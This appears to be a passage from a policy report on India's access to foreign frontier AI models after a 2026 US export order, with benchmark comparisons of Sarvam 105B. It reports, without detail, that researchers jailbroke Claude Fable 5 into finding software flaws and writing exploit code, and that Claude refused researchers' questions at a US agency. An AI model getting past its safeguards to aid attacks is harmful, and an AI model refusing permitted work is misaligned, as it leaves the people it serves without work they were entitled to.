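Some Indian lawyers and consultants object less to American controls than to their unpredictability. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, said in July that India "should not settle for discretionary access". In *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026), he asks for the treatment the US gives its allies, or at least a transparent framework for trusted partners. Jaspreet Bindra, co-founder of the consultancy AI&Beyond, wants published tiers of eligibility, because case-by-case approval makes access "a bilateral bargaining tool". With tiers,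 an Indian agency would know in advance which models it qualified for and on what conditions.

Narendran would base the framework on Pax Silica, a coalition the United States launched in December 2025 to counter China by coordinating its partners' supplies of chips, critical minerals and AI. India joined in February 2026. Membership lets it take part in the coalition's discussions but did not exempt it from the June directive.

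American officials then tried to reassure New Delhi. According to Krishnan in Hindustan Times' *After Anthropic curbs, US reassures India on tech access*, they said that "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off". Krishnan added that India would have to wait and see. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state in the talks, publicly promised only a "gradual measured approach" to releasing Anthropic's models. Gupta reports that Mythos 5 was still available only to the original Glasswing partners in early July. This did not break the US assurance, which covers only access that Washington has already allowed.

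A written framework would be harder to abandon than a remark in a meeting, but a government that can restrict exports for security reasons can usually suspend a framework for the same reasons. The supplier is also unlikely to resist on principle. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, said in Delhi in December that democracies should stay at the frontier of AI "even if that sometimes means export controls", according to Business Standard.

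Yadav (2026), who teaches at a business school in Mumbai, argues in *The fable lesson* that India has leverage because no AI company can ignore a market of its size. That should help with prices and terms of service, but less with export controls, which the companies don't decide. Yadav also recommends that India use models from several countries, and quotes an Indian founder, Saket Dandotia, as saying that diversification gives India time but not independence.

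According to Gupta, a company that changes models has to repeat its performance tests, retraining and regulatory certification. An agreement that guaranteed several months' notice before access ended would allow time for most of that work, so it might be more useful to an Indian office than a general promise of trust. Nothing in the reports of the talks suggests that Washington has offered such an agreement.

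### Anthropic's lab and the reported rule

On 3 December 2026, less than a month after the report that officials might tell departments to avoid foreign frontier models, Anthropic announced a lab in India that would use its models in government. Dasgupta reports in *Anthropic to set up India lab to apply AI to citizen services* that a small team of locally hired engineers will start in early 2027, applying existing Claude models to problems that public bodies, research institutions and non-profits have already chosen. The first projects could include portals for paying property tax, possibly with a state government. Anthropic also said it was working with CERT-In on cyber defence and with the National e-Governance Division, a government body for digital services, on how citizen services are built. Business Standard's *Anthropic to launch frontier AI lab in India to support development goals*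 says central and state agencies will take part.

These are a company's plans, and neither newspaper names a department that has signed up for a first project. Still, Anthropic probably doesn't expect a general ban, since that would make the plans an odd risk.

Whether the lab and the Mythos trial contradict the reported rule depends on which version of the rule is meant. They are compatible with a request to "prioritise" Indian models, but much harder to square with an instruction to "completely avoid" foreign frontier ones:

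| Work | Model | Under the "completely avoid" version |
|---|---|---|
| AI applications for the three armed services | Sarvam's, under the October agreement | Allowed |
| Government services for which Krishnan said it uses hosting like Sarvam's | Not named; possibly foreign open-weight models | Depends on whether the models count as frontier |
| Property-tax and similar portals | Claude, possibly from 2027 | Allowed unless the department counts as critical |
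| CERT-In's search for software flaws | Mythos, on small datasets | Forbidden, if CERT-In counts as critical |

A division by sensitivity explains the first three rows better than the fourth, since few civilian agencies handle more sensitive material than CERT-In. The agency went to a foreign supplier because the substitutes were weaker at this job, and it managed the risk by limiting what it sent. Krishnan's "judicious mix" requires this kind of judgement about a task and its data, which a ban covering whole departments would have prevented.

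Ministry sources took a similar view on 3 November, six days before the Business Standard article. In a report from the news agency PTI, carried by Free Press Journal, they said that regulators should write AI rules for their own sectors because a strict rule from MeitY "affects everyone". This doesn't rule out a ban in defence. The defence ministry has its own secrets and its own agreement with Sarvam, and may well want stricter rules than MeitY does.

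### Proving the tools first

Ajay Shah, an economist at the research group XKDR Forum, and Siddharth Raman, chief technology officer of a legal-analytics company, reject the idea of a sovereign model. In *Govt's AI strategy problem* (2026), they call it "just industrial policy" and describe the defence argument for it as weak. They point out that India already buys most of its defence equipment and that its Tejas fighter flies with an American engine. They argue that a drone made entirely of Indian parts would cost too much and might lose to a Chinese one. They would rather India built defence equipment with Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which also want equipment free of Chinese parts.

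The engine is an awkward comparison for hosted models. Once India has the engine, the supplier can withhold spare parts but can't stop the aircraft in mid-flight, whereas it can cut off a hosted model immediately by closing the account. An open-weight model running on an Indian machine is much more like the engine. Shah and Raman also argue that Indian firms don't need the latest models, citing Raman's company, which processes millions of court orders with older and open-source ones. If that were also true of government offices, neither losing foreign frontier models nor being banned from using them would do them much harm.

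Companies that sell across borders make a milder case. Kishore Balaji of IBM India said at the December conference that a fully sovereign set of technologies "may not be possible or even necessary". IBM would lose business under a strict rule, so his remark is not surprising. Ashish Arora's view is more telling. He runs Airtel's data-centre company and wants India to stay open to foreign technology, but he accepted that defence and banking need tighter controls, Business Standard reports.

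The critics' best argument is about mistakes. The computer science student writing in Rising Kashmir warns that a rule meant to prevent leaks could leave a defence analyst with wrong summaries of intelligence reports, and that a wrong summary is worse than a leak that never happens. This comparison is unfair as it stands because it assumes that the mistake happens and the leak does not, but it can be fixed.

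In an example with invented figures, a hosted foreign model gets 20 of 1,000 summaries seriously wrong, an Indian model gets 50 seriously wrong, and hosting carries a one-in-1,000 chance of exposing the whole batch. Requiring the Indian model adds 30 serious mistakes and removes that chance of a leak. This reduces the expected harm only if the leak would be more than 30,000 times as bad as one mistake. A leak of routine letters to suppliers would not be, but a leak of files that identify informants across a border could be, especially since an analyst can catch some of the mistakes and nobody can undo a leak.

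Suppose the office can also run a foreign open-weight model on its own air-gapped machine, and that this model gets 30 summaries wrong. Requiring the Indian model instead would add 20 mistakes without preventing any leaks through hosting. Defenders of the requirement would have to rely on the danger of hidden triggers or on what India learns by using its own models. These may be good reasons, but people worry about ChatGPT in a defence office because of leaks through hosting.

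The case for combining Indian and foreign models depends on error rates that nobody has published. Rising Kashmir therefore asks the government to release test results before it issues any order, and to name the languages that each model really supports. *An intelligent way to ensure AI sovereignty* (Aneja, 2026) goes further, proposing that government purchasing require independent testing. Indian and foreign suppliers alike would have to show that their models work in Indian languages and are safe in the settings where officials will use them, and high-stakes uses would need monitoring afterwards. On this view, India can be sovereign without having built the models, by "choosing between them on terms India has set".

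Aneja admits that the tests are a problem. A review of 445 benchmarks for language models found that only 16 per cent used rigorous methods to compare models, and many Indian languages have no test data at all. In defence, publishing a list of the army model's mistakes would also help an enemy fool it. The government could publish results on ordinary work, such as translating and summarising public documents, and have security-cleared testers outside the buying department examine the military tasks in secret. That would take some months, but officials expect several of the Indian models to need another 12 to 15 months before release, so there is time to test the ones that exist.

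## Whether India could lose access to foreign models

India has lost access to a foreign frontier model once. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its two newest models, and the company switched both off for everyone. One returned after 19 days. This is the best evidence so far that a foreign government might cut off India's access, though the models had been out for only three days and few people depended on them yet.

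### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems) that block requests that could help someone attack software. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was released only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing.

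The order was a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its main demand, that "until further notice" Anthropic apply for a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's foreign staff. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide but kept its other models running.

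Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted the model into identifying several software flaws and writing code that showed how to exploit one of them. Sharma's *Why US has restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos* reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "refused" to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model.

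Anthropic objected that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but if it is correct, nearly everything the order denied foreigners was available elsewhere. The company also objected to the procedure. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

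On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the order to let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, and Anthropic restored it for American ones that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time but also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

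Mythos 5 did not return to India with Fable 5. Gupta attributes this to remaining US export restrictions, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as withdrawing them for Mythos 5 too. Foreign partners were still waiting because Anthropic was "coordinating" with the US government over whom to admit. For an Indian agency, this is in one way worse than a formal order, because there is no text to challenge and no licence to apply for.

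The order's legal basis was questionable. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over a network is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that someone who sends a prompt and gets a reply never sees the model's parameters or code, so it is a stretch to say that Anthropic has "released" its technology to that person. An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

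This offers India little reassurance. The controls ended a week after the lawsuit began, and in a crisis a week without a model could matter more than an eventual win in court. A bill before Congress at the time, the Remote Access Security Act, would also give the department clear authority over remote access.

### Disruption in India, measured and predicted

The best-documented disruption in India was at Ashoka University, where Suvrankar Datta leads a health-care AI lab. He had planned to test Fable 5 on the lab's medical benchmarks. In Mint's *Indian AI startups confront new risks after Anthropic pulls Fable 5*, Datta said that "everything stopped" and the team went back to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), which had just agreed to give Claude to 50,000 employees, also had to use older models.

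Analysts in Business Today's *Indian IT’s AI partnerships face first sovereignty scare* expected no immediate harm to India's large IT companies. Most of these companies were still running pilots, and many had more than one supplier. TCS, for example, also worked with OpenAI and the French company Mistral.

Much of the rest was prediction. Neehar Pathare, who runs the cybersecurity company 63SATS Cybertech, said that Indian banks and fintech companies were designing automated security tests around such models (Das and Aryan, 2026, *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI*). He said that without the models, repairing a flaw would take weeks instead of hours. He did not name a bank. Few Indian banks can have been using Mythos 5, which had been released only to a small group of partners, three days before the order. Pankit Desai of Sequretek, another security company,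 thought that losing Fable 5 would hardly matter but that losing Mythos 5 was a setback.

Aryan Grover, the founder of a legal-technology startup, expected Anthropic to relaunch Fable 5 for Americans only. His prediction was wrong about Fable 5 but close to what happened with Mythos 5.

None of these people gave a figure for lost revenue or named a service that had failed. Akshat Jain, another founder, told Mint that nobody had built much on Fable 5 after three days, whereas after a month companies would have assigned teams and budgets to it. The order's early timing is probably part of why the disruption was small, so we can learn little from it about losing a model that an office has used for a year.

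### The government's response

A senior official told Das and Aryan that India would pursue access through diplomacy, while companies would have to deal with any loss of revenue themselves. Those diplomatic efforts led to the assurance that Krishnan brought back from Washington in late June. Krishnan said in The Financial Express' *Pax Silica Summit* that India had asked for the assurance because "we can't have abrupt cutoffs" if the government is to use a technology.

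The Indian government reviewed the IndiaAI Mission. Officials told the Financial Express, in a report carried by Telecom Live, that discussions centred on sovereignty, safety, talent and research. Sovereignty here meant keeping critical infrastructure, datasets and capabilities available to Indian users whatever happened abroad. But the officials also said that, with tens of thousands of open-source models available, the question was "no longer simply about creating another model". That is an odd basis for a rule requiring Indian models. It suggests that in June at least some officials cared more about guaranteed access than about whether the models were made in India.

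The Free Press Journal, citing The Economic Times, reported that the government had also asked NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in India's AI strategy. The options were to expand the Mission or start a new programme, and the next phase would include more data centres in India.

Das and Aryan report that the government was already seeking a much larger budget for the Mission's next phase before the June order, so the order was not the only cause of the push for domestic AI. Officials had made no final decisions on structure or funding when the Financial Express wrote about the review. The order gave supporters of domestic AI a vivid example, but it's hard to tell how much it changed policy.

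MeitY's immediate response was more modest. Besides testing code with its weaker substitutes for Mythos, it encouraged departments to spend at least 15 per cent of their IT budgets on cybersecurity, according to Gupta.

### Other ways to lose access

A supplier's terms can forbid a use that its customer considers essential. Anthropic and the Pentagon, which had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, disagreed over such terms. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted to rule out fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

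When the talks failed, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 under two laws. The designations let the Pentagon bar the company's products from its contracts. A federal court in California struck down one designation in August, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), published in mid-November, reports that Anthropic has challenged that ruling. Contractors that rely on Anthropic's models still face legal risk.

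In this case, the army's own ministry excluded the supplier, rather than the supplier cutting off the army. But the judges' reasons are relevant to India's military. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms. The court found that, even though Anthropic meant no harm, it was reasonable to fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

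The court also accepted that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) notes. An army with a working model can therefore still be unable to use it for some tasks. If the army downloads an open-weight model, the supplier no longer controls its account, but the army would have to retrain the model to remove the refusals it learned in training. An Indian model could also refuse tasks, though HQ IDS could ask Sarvam to change it.

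The dispute also gives a rough idea of how long it takes to replace a model. The Pentagon's deadline for ending its work with Anthropic was 30 September, almost seven months after the designation. The lawsuits may have complicated the schedule, but the Pentagon could plan the change, had plenty of money and could turn to other American suppliers, all of which should make replacing a model easier.

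In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, which Business Today describes as India's second-largest private oil refiner, from its cloud services, email and Teams. The European Union had imposed sanctions on Nayara earlier that month because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns almost half of it. Microsoft restored the services by the end of the month, after Nayara went to court in Delhi.

Nayara lost office software, not an AI model, but a company that can close an email account can close an AI account just as easily. Unlike the June order, Nayara's cut-off came from an American supplier responding to European sanctions, and neither the US nor the Indian government had asked for it. An assurance from Washington would not have prevented it. India's armed forces use a great deal of Russian equipment, so an Indian defence company could one day face a similar cut-off.

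A supplier may also retire a model, raise its price or leave an unprofitable market. None of the Indian cases from 2025 and 2026 was of this kind, and India's size makes a complete withdrawal unlikely. Anthropic, for example, counts India as its second-largest market.

Smaller changes are more likely than a loss of access, and they can still suddenly break a working system. When Fable 5 came back in July, it redirected more coding requests to Opus 4.8 than it had in June. Subscribers could use it for up to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July and had to pay with credits after that. An office that had built a code-checking tool on Fable 5 might have kept its access but found that the tool cost more and worked less well.

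### What stops and what keeps running

The damage from a cut-off depends on where the office runs its model and on who can still improve it:

| Model | On the first day | After a year | What a foreign government could still withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted foreign model | Stops | Still unavailable, unless the supplier or government relents | Everything |
| Foreign open-weight model, already downloaded | Keeps running | Same model, unless Indian engineers retrain it | New versions and chips |
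| Indian model on Indian machines | Keeps running | Its developer can release better versions | Chips |
| Indian model in a foreign company's cloud | Stops if the cloud company has to comply | Running again, if the developer has found other machines | The cloud service and chips |

On the first day of a cutoff, a foreign model already downloaded in India would be no more likely to stop working than an Indian one. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, US export rules also exempt software that is already widely available to the public. That exemption seems to fit a published open-weight model better than a hosted one. Even if the US removed it, the US would have no practical way to delete copies already in India.

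The Indian model's advantage appears later. After a year, a frozen model will not know about recent weapons or newly discovered software flaws unless the office supplies that information or retrains the model. An Indian developer that trained its own model should be better at these updates than an office that only downloaded one. But the developer would need enough computing power during the crisis, and the chips come from abroad.

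If a rule required Indian models but let departments run them in an American company's cloud, a cut-off could stop those models on the same day it stopped Claude.

### From 19 days to a long crisis

June's interruption lasted nineteen days, or about 5 per cent of a year. By the rough calculation used earlier, an Indian model that is 80 per cent as useful as a foreign one is the better choice only if the foreign one is unavailable for more than 73 days a year. One interruption like June's is far too short to meet that threshold.

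For Mythos, the strongest cybersecurity model, though, India lost far more time waiting for access than it did to the June order. CERT-In's wait seems to have lasted from April until the autumn. An office that compares models should count the months spent negotiating for access as well as any interruptions, since the model is unavailable in both cases.

The June order is also a poor guide to how long a deliberate cut-off would last. The order concerned one model's safeguards, and American officials wanted the model back on sale once Anthropic had fixed them. It hit American customers as hard as Indian ones, so Anthropic and the administration both had good reason to settle quickly. If a cut-off were aimed at India during a war or a dispute over Russian oil, American users would keep their access, so there would be less pressure to end it, and Anthropic could not end it by training a better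 classifier. Such a cut-off would also be easier to carry out, because blocking the accounts of Indian ministries is much simpler than checking the nationality of every user.

On the other hand, nothing in June shows that Washington wants to use AI models against India. It treated Indians the same way it treated Britons and Canadians. The United States also wants India in Pax Silica, and cutting off a partner would give every other partner a reason to buy elsewhere. A long, targeted cut-off therefore seems unlikely in any given year, but more plausible than before June, because Washington has shown that it will stop a model within hours and without consulting its allies. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the US export-control bureau, later told Congress that the June order had not gone through a review by other agencies and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026).

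### Would several suppliers be enough?

Some people who took the June order seriously concluded that India could avoid depending on any one company instead of building everything at home. In ETV Bharat's *Assured That Access To AI Tech Once Provided Will Not Be Cut-Off* (2026), Krishnan says that a country needs "at least three or four reliable and trusted sources of supply" for a range of technologies. Aditya Verma, a co-founder of the astrology company Astroyogi, told Mint that his company already sends different tasks to different suppliers and keeps switching between them.

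This would have worked well in June, when an office that lost Fable 5 could have switched to Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same evening and lost only the difference in quality. This approach would also protect against most disputes over terms of use and most commercial withdrawals, since those usually involve one company at a time.

Using several suppliers gives much less protection against government action, because one order can stop several of them at once. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that on 26 June, while the controls on Anthropic were still in force, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the US government's request. An Indian office with accounts at both companies would have had access to neither company's newest model.

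Suppose, using invented figures, that an Indian military office has three American suppliers and that each has a 5 per cent chance of cutting it off in a given year for reasons of its own. If those reasons are unrelated, the chance of losing all three in the same year is one in 8,000. Adding a 1 per cent chance that Washington orders all American companies to stop serving the Indian military raises that to about one in 100, and a fourth American supplier would barely reduce it.

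A supplier from another country helps more. Mistral is outside the US government's direct control, although the Nayara case shows that European sanctions can reach India too. Chinese companies would probably keep serving India during an American cut-off, but few people would want to rely on their servers in a border crisis with China. A model that no foreign company or government can switch off helps most. It could be an Indian model or a foreign open-weight one that the office has already downloaded.

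Several suppliers of hosted models are probably enough for a tax office or a public university, since it can get through a month of disrupted service. A military headquarters needs at least one model running on its own machines, and it needs to know that the model can do the work. It could test this by switching off its foreign models for a week and seeing which tasks fail.

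## How Indian models compare with the strongest foreign ones

On older tests of mathematics and general knowledge, Sarvam 105B, the most thoroughly tested Indian model, does about as well as good foreign open-weight models of its size. On harder tests it usually does worse than they do, and it is much further behind the frontier models. In August 2026 its score on a widely used index was about 19 per cent of the leading model's. That is hard to reconcile with the unnamed official's remark to Business Standard that some Indian models had up to 80 per cent of the capacity of leading frontier models.

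### What "80 per cent" could mean

A senior MeitY official had given similar numbers on 30 June, according to Rediff, saying that if a frontier model is "100 per cent capable", open-source and Indian models were "probably 60-70-80 per cent capable". The official was explaining how India could cope with American restrictions, and had just mentioned testing software for flaws. The remark also covered foreign open-source models, so the 80 may have referred to one of those. The November claim could be the same rough estimate with the foreign models and the "probably" left out, though nobody has confirmed this.

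A percentage of this kind is meaningless unless it is tied to a specific test, because the gap between the same two models varies widely from test to test. A score of zero on that test must also mean no ability, which isn't true of many tests. On a multiple-choice test with four options, for example, a model that guesses at random scores about 25 out of 100. If the best model scores 90, the guessing model has 28 per cent of its "capacity" despite having no ability in the subject.

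Near the top of a scale, expressing a weaker model's score as a percentage of the best model's makes the weaker model look better than it is. Suppose the best model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and an Indian model answers 76. The Indian model has 80 per cent of the best model's score, but it makes 24 mistakes where the best model makes five. For this reason, Rising Kashmir accepts 80 per cent for a school essay but not for summaries of intelligence reports.

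### How Sarvam 105B works

Sarvam announced the model and the smaller Sarvam 30B in February 2026. It had trained both from scratch in India, on computers that the IndiaAI Mission provided. It had adapted its earlier model, Sarvam-M, from one by the French company Mistral. At first nobody outside Sarvam could download the new models. In CNA's *Does India's new AI model live up to claims*, Abhishek Chatterjee, who runs an AI automation company, said he was impressed but needed the parameters to check Sarvam's claims. Sarvam then published the parameters under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them.

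Despite its name, Sarvam 105B has 106 billion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 10 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word).

Most of the parameters belong to small networks called experts, and a typical layer of the model has 128 of them. When a token reaches the layer, a component called the router scores the experts and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. One further expert processes every token. The layer combines the results, giving more weight to the experts that scored higher, and passes them to the next layer, which has its own router and experts. The name "expert" is a little misleading, because nobody assigns the networks subjects such as law or chemistry, and their division of labour emerges during training. The developer also has to stop the router from sending too many tokens to the same few experts, since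 the others would then learn very little.

This design saves calculation but not memory. Processing each token takes roughly as much arithmetic as in a 10-billion-parameter model, but the computer has to hold all 106 billion parameters because the next token might require any of them. At two bytes each, they take up about 212 gigabytes. In November Sarvam released a compressed version of an updated model that takes up 65 gigabytes. *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行* (葉, 2026) reports that this version runs on a single Nvidia card with 96 gigabytes of memory, so an air-gapped office would need only one well-equipped workstation.

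### The developer's results

In the documentation for the original model, Sarvam compared it with three foreign open-weight models: GLM-4.5-Air from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, gpt-oss-120B from OpenAI, and Qwen3-Next-80B from the Chinese company Alibaba. Selected scores follow, and higher is better.

| Test | What the model has to do | Sarvam 105B | GLM-4.5-Air | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
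|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Solve school competition problems | 98.6 | 97.2 | 97.0 | 98.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 81.7 | 81.4 | 80.8 | 82.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Write short programs | 71.7 | 59.5 | 72.3 | 68.7 |
| Arena Hard v2 | Respond to open-ended requests | 71.0 | 68.1 | 88.5 | 68.2 |
| BrowseComp | Find obscure facts on the web | 49.5 | 21.3 | – | 38.0 |
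| τ²-bench | Serve simulated customers, using software tools | 68.3 | 53.2 | 65.8 | 55.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair faults in real software | 45.0 | 57.6 | 50.6 | 60.9 |

These are good results for a company's first large model. Sarvam 105B comes first on three of the seven tests and last only on repairing software. Sarvam says the model stays "within a narrow margin of frontier models", but the comparison includes no frontier models.

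Some of the tests are too easy to show much difference between models. On MATH-500 all four models score between 97 and 98.6, so a much stronger model could score only slightly higher. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, no longer uses MATH-500. It removed MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench from its main index in January 2026, before Sarvam released the model.

### What independent testers found in April

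Artificial Analysis combines the results of several tests into an Intelligence Index. The version in use in April 2026 weighted four categories equally: work as an agent, coding, scientific reasoning and general ability. In Artificial Analysis's *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), Sarvam 105B scores 18. Among open-weight models of similar size, gpt-oss-120B scores 33, Mistral Small 4 27, GLM-4.5-Air 23 and INTELLECT-3 22. Sarvam 105B still improved on the company's earlier Sarvam-M, which scored 8.

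CNA reports that gpt-oss-120B, the strongest of the four rivals, uses about 5.1 billion parameters per token, roughly half as many as Sarvam 105B. Artificial Analysis says that all four use more than Sarvam 105B, which might partly explain Sarvam's lower score, but its claim appears to be wrong for gpt-oss-120B.

Sarvam 105B did especially badly on TerminalBench Hard, which tests whether a model can complete long technical jobs by typing commands into a computer. Artificial Analysis used 44 of its tasks, including recovering a password, breaking an old cipher, working out what an unfamiliar program does and modernising old business software. A model passes a task only if its result passes every automatic check. Each model tries each task three times, making 132 attempts. Sarvam 105B succeeded in two (1.5 per cent) and GLM-4.5-Air in 27 (20.5 per cent). The much smaller Sarvam 30B succeeded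 in three, so the larger model's extra parameters made no visible difference on this test.

The other weak result was on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that adds points for right answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and gives nothing for declining to answer. Sarvam 105B scored −60. If each right answer gained one point and each wrong answer lost one, a model that answered 100 questions would get that score with 20 right. Artificial Analysis found that both Sarvam models tended to answer when they should have declined. For an intelligence office, this is worse than getting no answer, because a reader can't tell the invented answers from the correct ones.

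On a group of agentic tests, however, Sarvam 105B scored 25, ahead of GLM-4.5-Air's 21 and INTELLECT-3's 20. It also narrowly beat GLM-4.5-Air on GDPval-AA, in which models produce the kinds of documents professionals make. The model therefore seems better suited to office work than to technical work at a command line.

### One rival, six percentages

Dividing Sarvam 105B's scores by those of GLM-4.5-Air shows how much the choice of test matters.

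| Test | Tester | Sarvam 105B | GLM-4.5-Air | Sarvam's score as a share of GLM's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Sarvam | 49.5 | 21.3 | 232% |
| MATH-500 | Sarvam | 98.6 | 97.2 | 101% |
| MMLU-Pro | Sarvam | 81.7 | 81.4 | 100% |
| Intelligence Index, April | Artificial Analysis | 18 | 23 | 78% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Sarvam | 45.0 | 57.6 | 78% |
| TerminalBench Hard | Artificial Analysis | 1.5 | 20.5 | 7% |

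Sarvam 105B scores well below the strongest foreign models. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the top score, 50, when Artificial Analysis launched that version of its index in January. Sarvam's score of 18 is 36 per cent of that. Stronger models had appeared by April, so its share of the top score was probably lower by then. An official who wanted to claim 80 per cent could cite a different test, such as Arena Hard, where Sarvam 105B has almost exactly 80 per cent of gpt-oss-120B's score, but gpt-oss-120B is not a frontier model.

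Some scores should not be compared as ratios. A ratio involving a negative score such as −60 is meaningless. GDPval-AA uses Elo ratings, as chess does, and only the differences between these ratings matter. Sarvam 105B's 773 is 116 per cent of GLM-4.5-Air's 665, but adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would change that figure to 106 per cent while leaving the gap between the two models the same.

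### Scores from different versions

By August, Sarvam 105B's score on the Intelligence Index had fallen from 18 to 11.9, according to Business Today's *The Cheapest AI in the World Is Indian* (2026). The index had changed in June, when Artificial Analysis replaced TerminalBench Hard and other parts of it and gave more weight to agentic tasks. gpt-oss-120B's score fell too, from 33 to 24.1. A similar change in January had lowered the top score from 73 to 50, although the models themselves had not become worse.

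Scores from different versions therefore cannot be compared directly. In August the leading model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored 63.1 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Sarvam 105B's score on the August version was 19 per cent of that. This percentage is approximate because Artificial Analysis had not run Sarvam 105B through the full set of tests and marked its score as an estimate. Dividing Sarvam's April score by 63.1 gives 29 per cent, but that calculation is invalid because it mixes two versions.

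India could run some of the stronger foreign models itself. On the August index, gpt-oss-120B scored twice as high as Sarvam 105B. Willison (2026) reports a score of 52 for Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight Chinese model with about a quarter of Sarvam's parameters. An office that chose Sarvam 105B over gpt-oss-120B would give up quality without gaining any protection against a cut-off. It would need another reason, such as better Indian-language performance or distrust of foreign training.

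### How far behind, and behind whom

Business Today puts Sarvam 105B about two years behind the frontier, because the first model to exceed 11.9 on the August version of the index was OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024.

Frontier models have improved quickly since Artificial Analysis first tested the model. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single scale meant to allow comparisons over time. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reports that on 24 April the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba scored between 155 and 158 on this scale. In its newsletter of 11 November, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174. The top score had risen by 16 points in under seven months, compared with a gap of only three points between the four companies' models in April. An Indian model with 80 per cent of the frontier's ability in April would have had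 to improve a great deal to keep that share.

This also weakens the claim officials relayed in May that Sarvam's and BharatGen's models were close to DeepSeek's. That might be true of R1, which made DeepSeek famous in January 2025. CNA used R1 and V3 to examine Sarvam's claim to rival DeepSeek, and noted that they use about 37 billion parameters per token. If Sarvam 105B matched them with 10 billion, it would be impressively efficient.

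But DeepSeek has released much stronger models since. According to Willison, its V4 Pro scored 53 in August, more than four times Sarvam 105B's estimated score. BharatGen's best-known language model, Param2, is even smaller than Sarvam 105B. Forbes India's *Five new sovereign AI models signal India’s bold leap at AI Summit* describes it as a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion parameters that supports 22 Indian languages. Willison puts V4 Pro at 1.7 trillion parameters, a hundred times as many. Size does not determine quality, as Qwen 3.8 27B shows, but BharatGen would need strong results to support a claim that Param2 is comparable to V4 Pro.

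### Newer Indian models

No independent test scores appear to exist for the recent Indian models Param2, EKA-1, Dhir and Chariot-1, or for Sarvam's newest model.

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Evidence on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | 106 billion | About 10 billion | Independent tests in April and developer's tests |
| Sarvam 30B | 32 billion | About 2.4 billion | Independent tests in April and rival's tests |
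| Sarvam-105B-1711 | 105 billion | 10.3 billion | Developer's tests |
| EKA-1 | 26.3 billion | 3.6 billion | Developer's tests |
| Param2 | 17 billion | – | No independent scores |
| Chariot-1 | 10.7 billion | 4 billion | Developer's tests |
| Dhir 5B | 5.09 billion | 1.79 billion | No independent scores |
| Dhir 2B | 2 billion | 2 billion | No independent scores |

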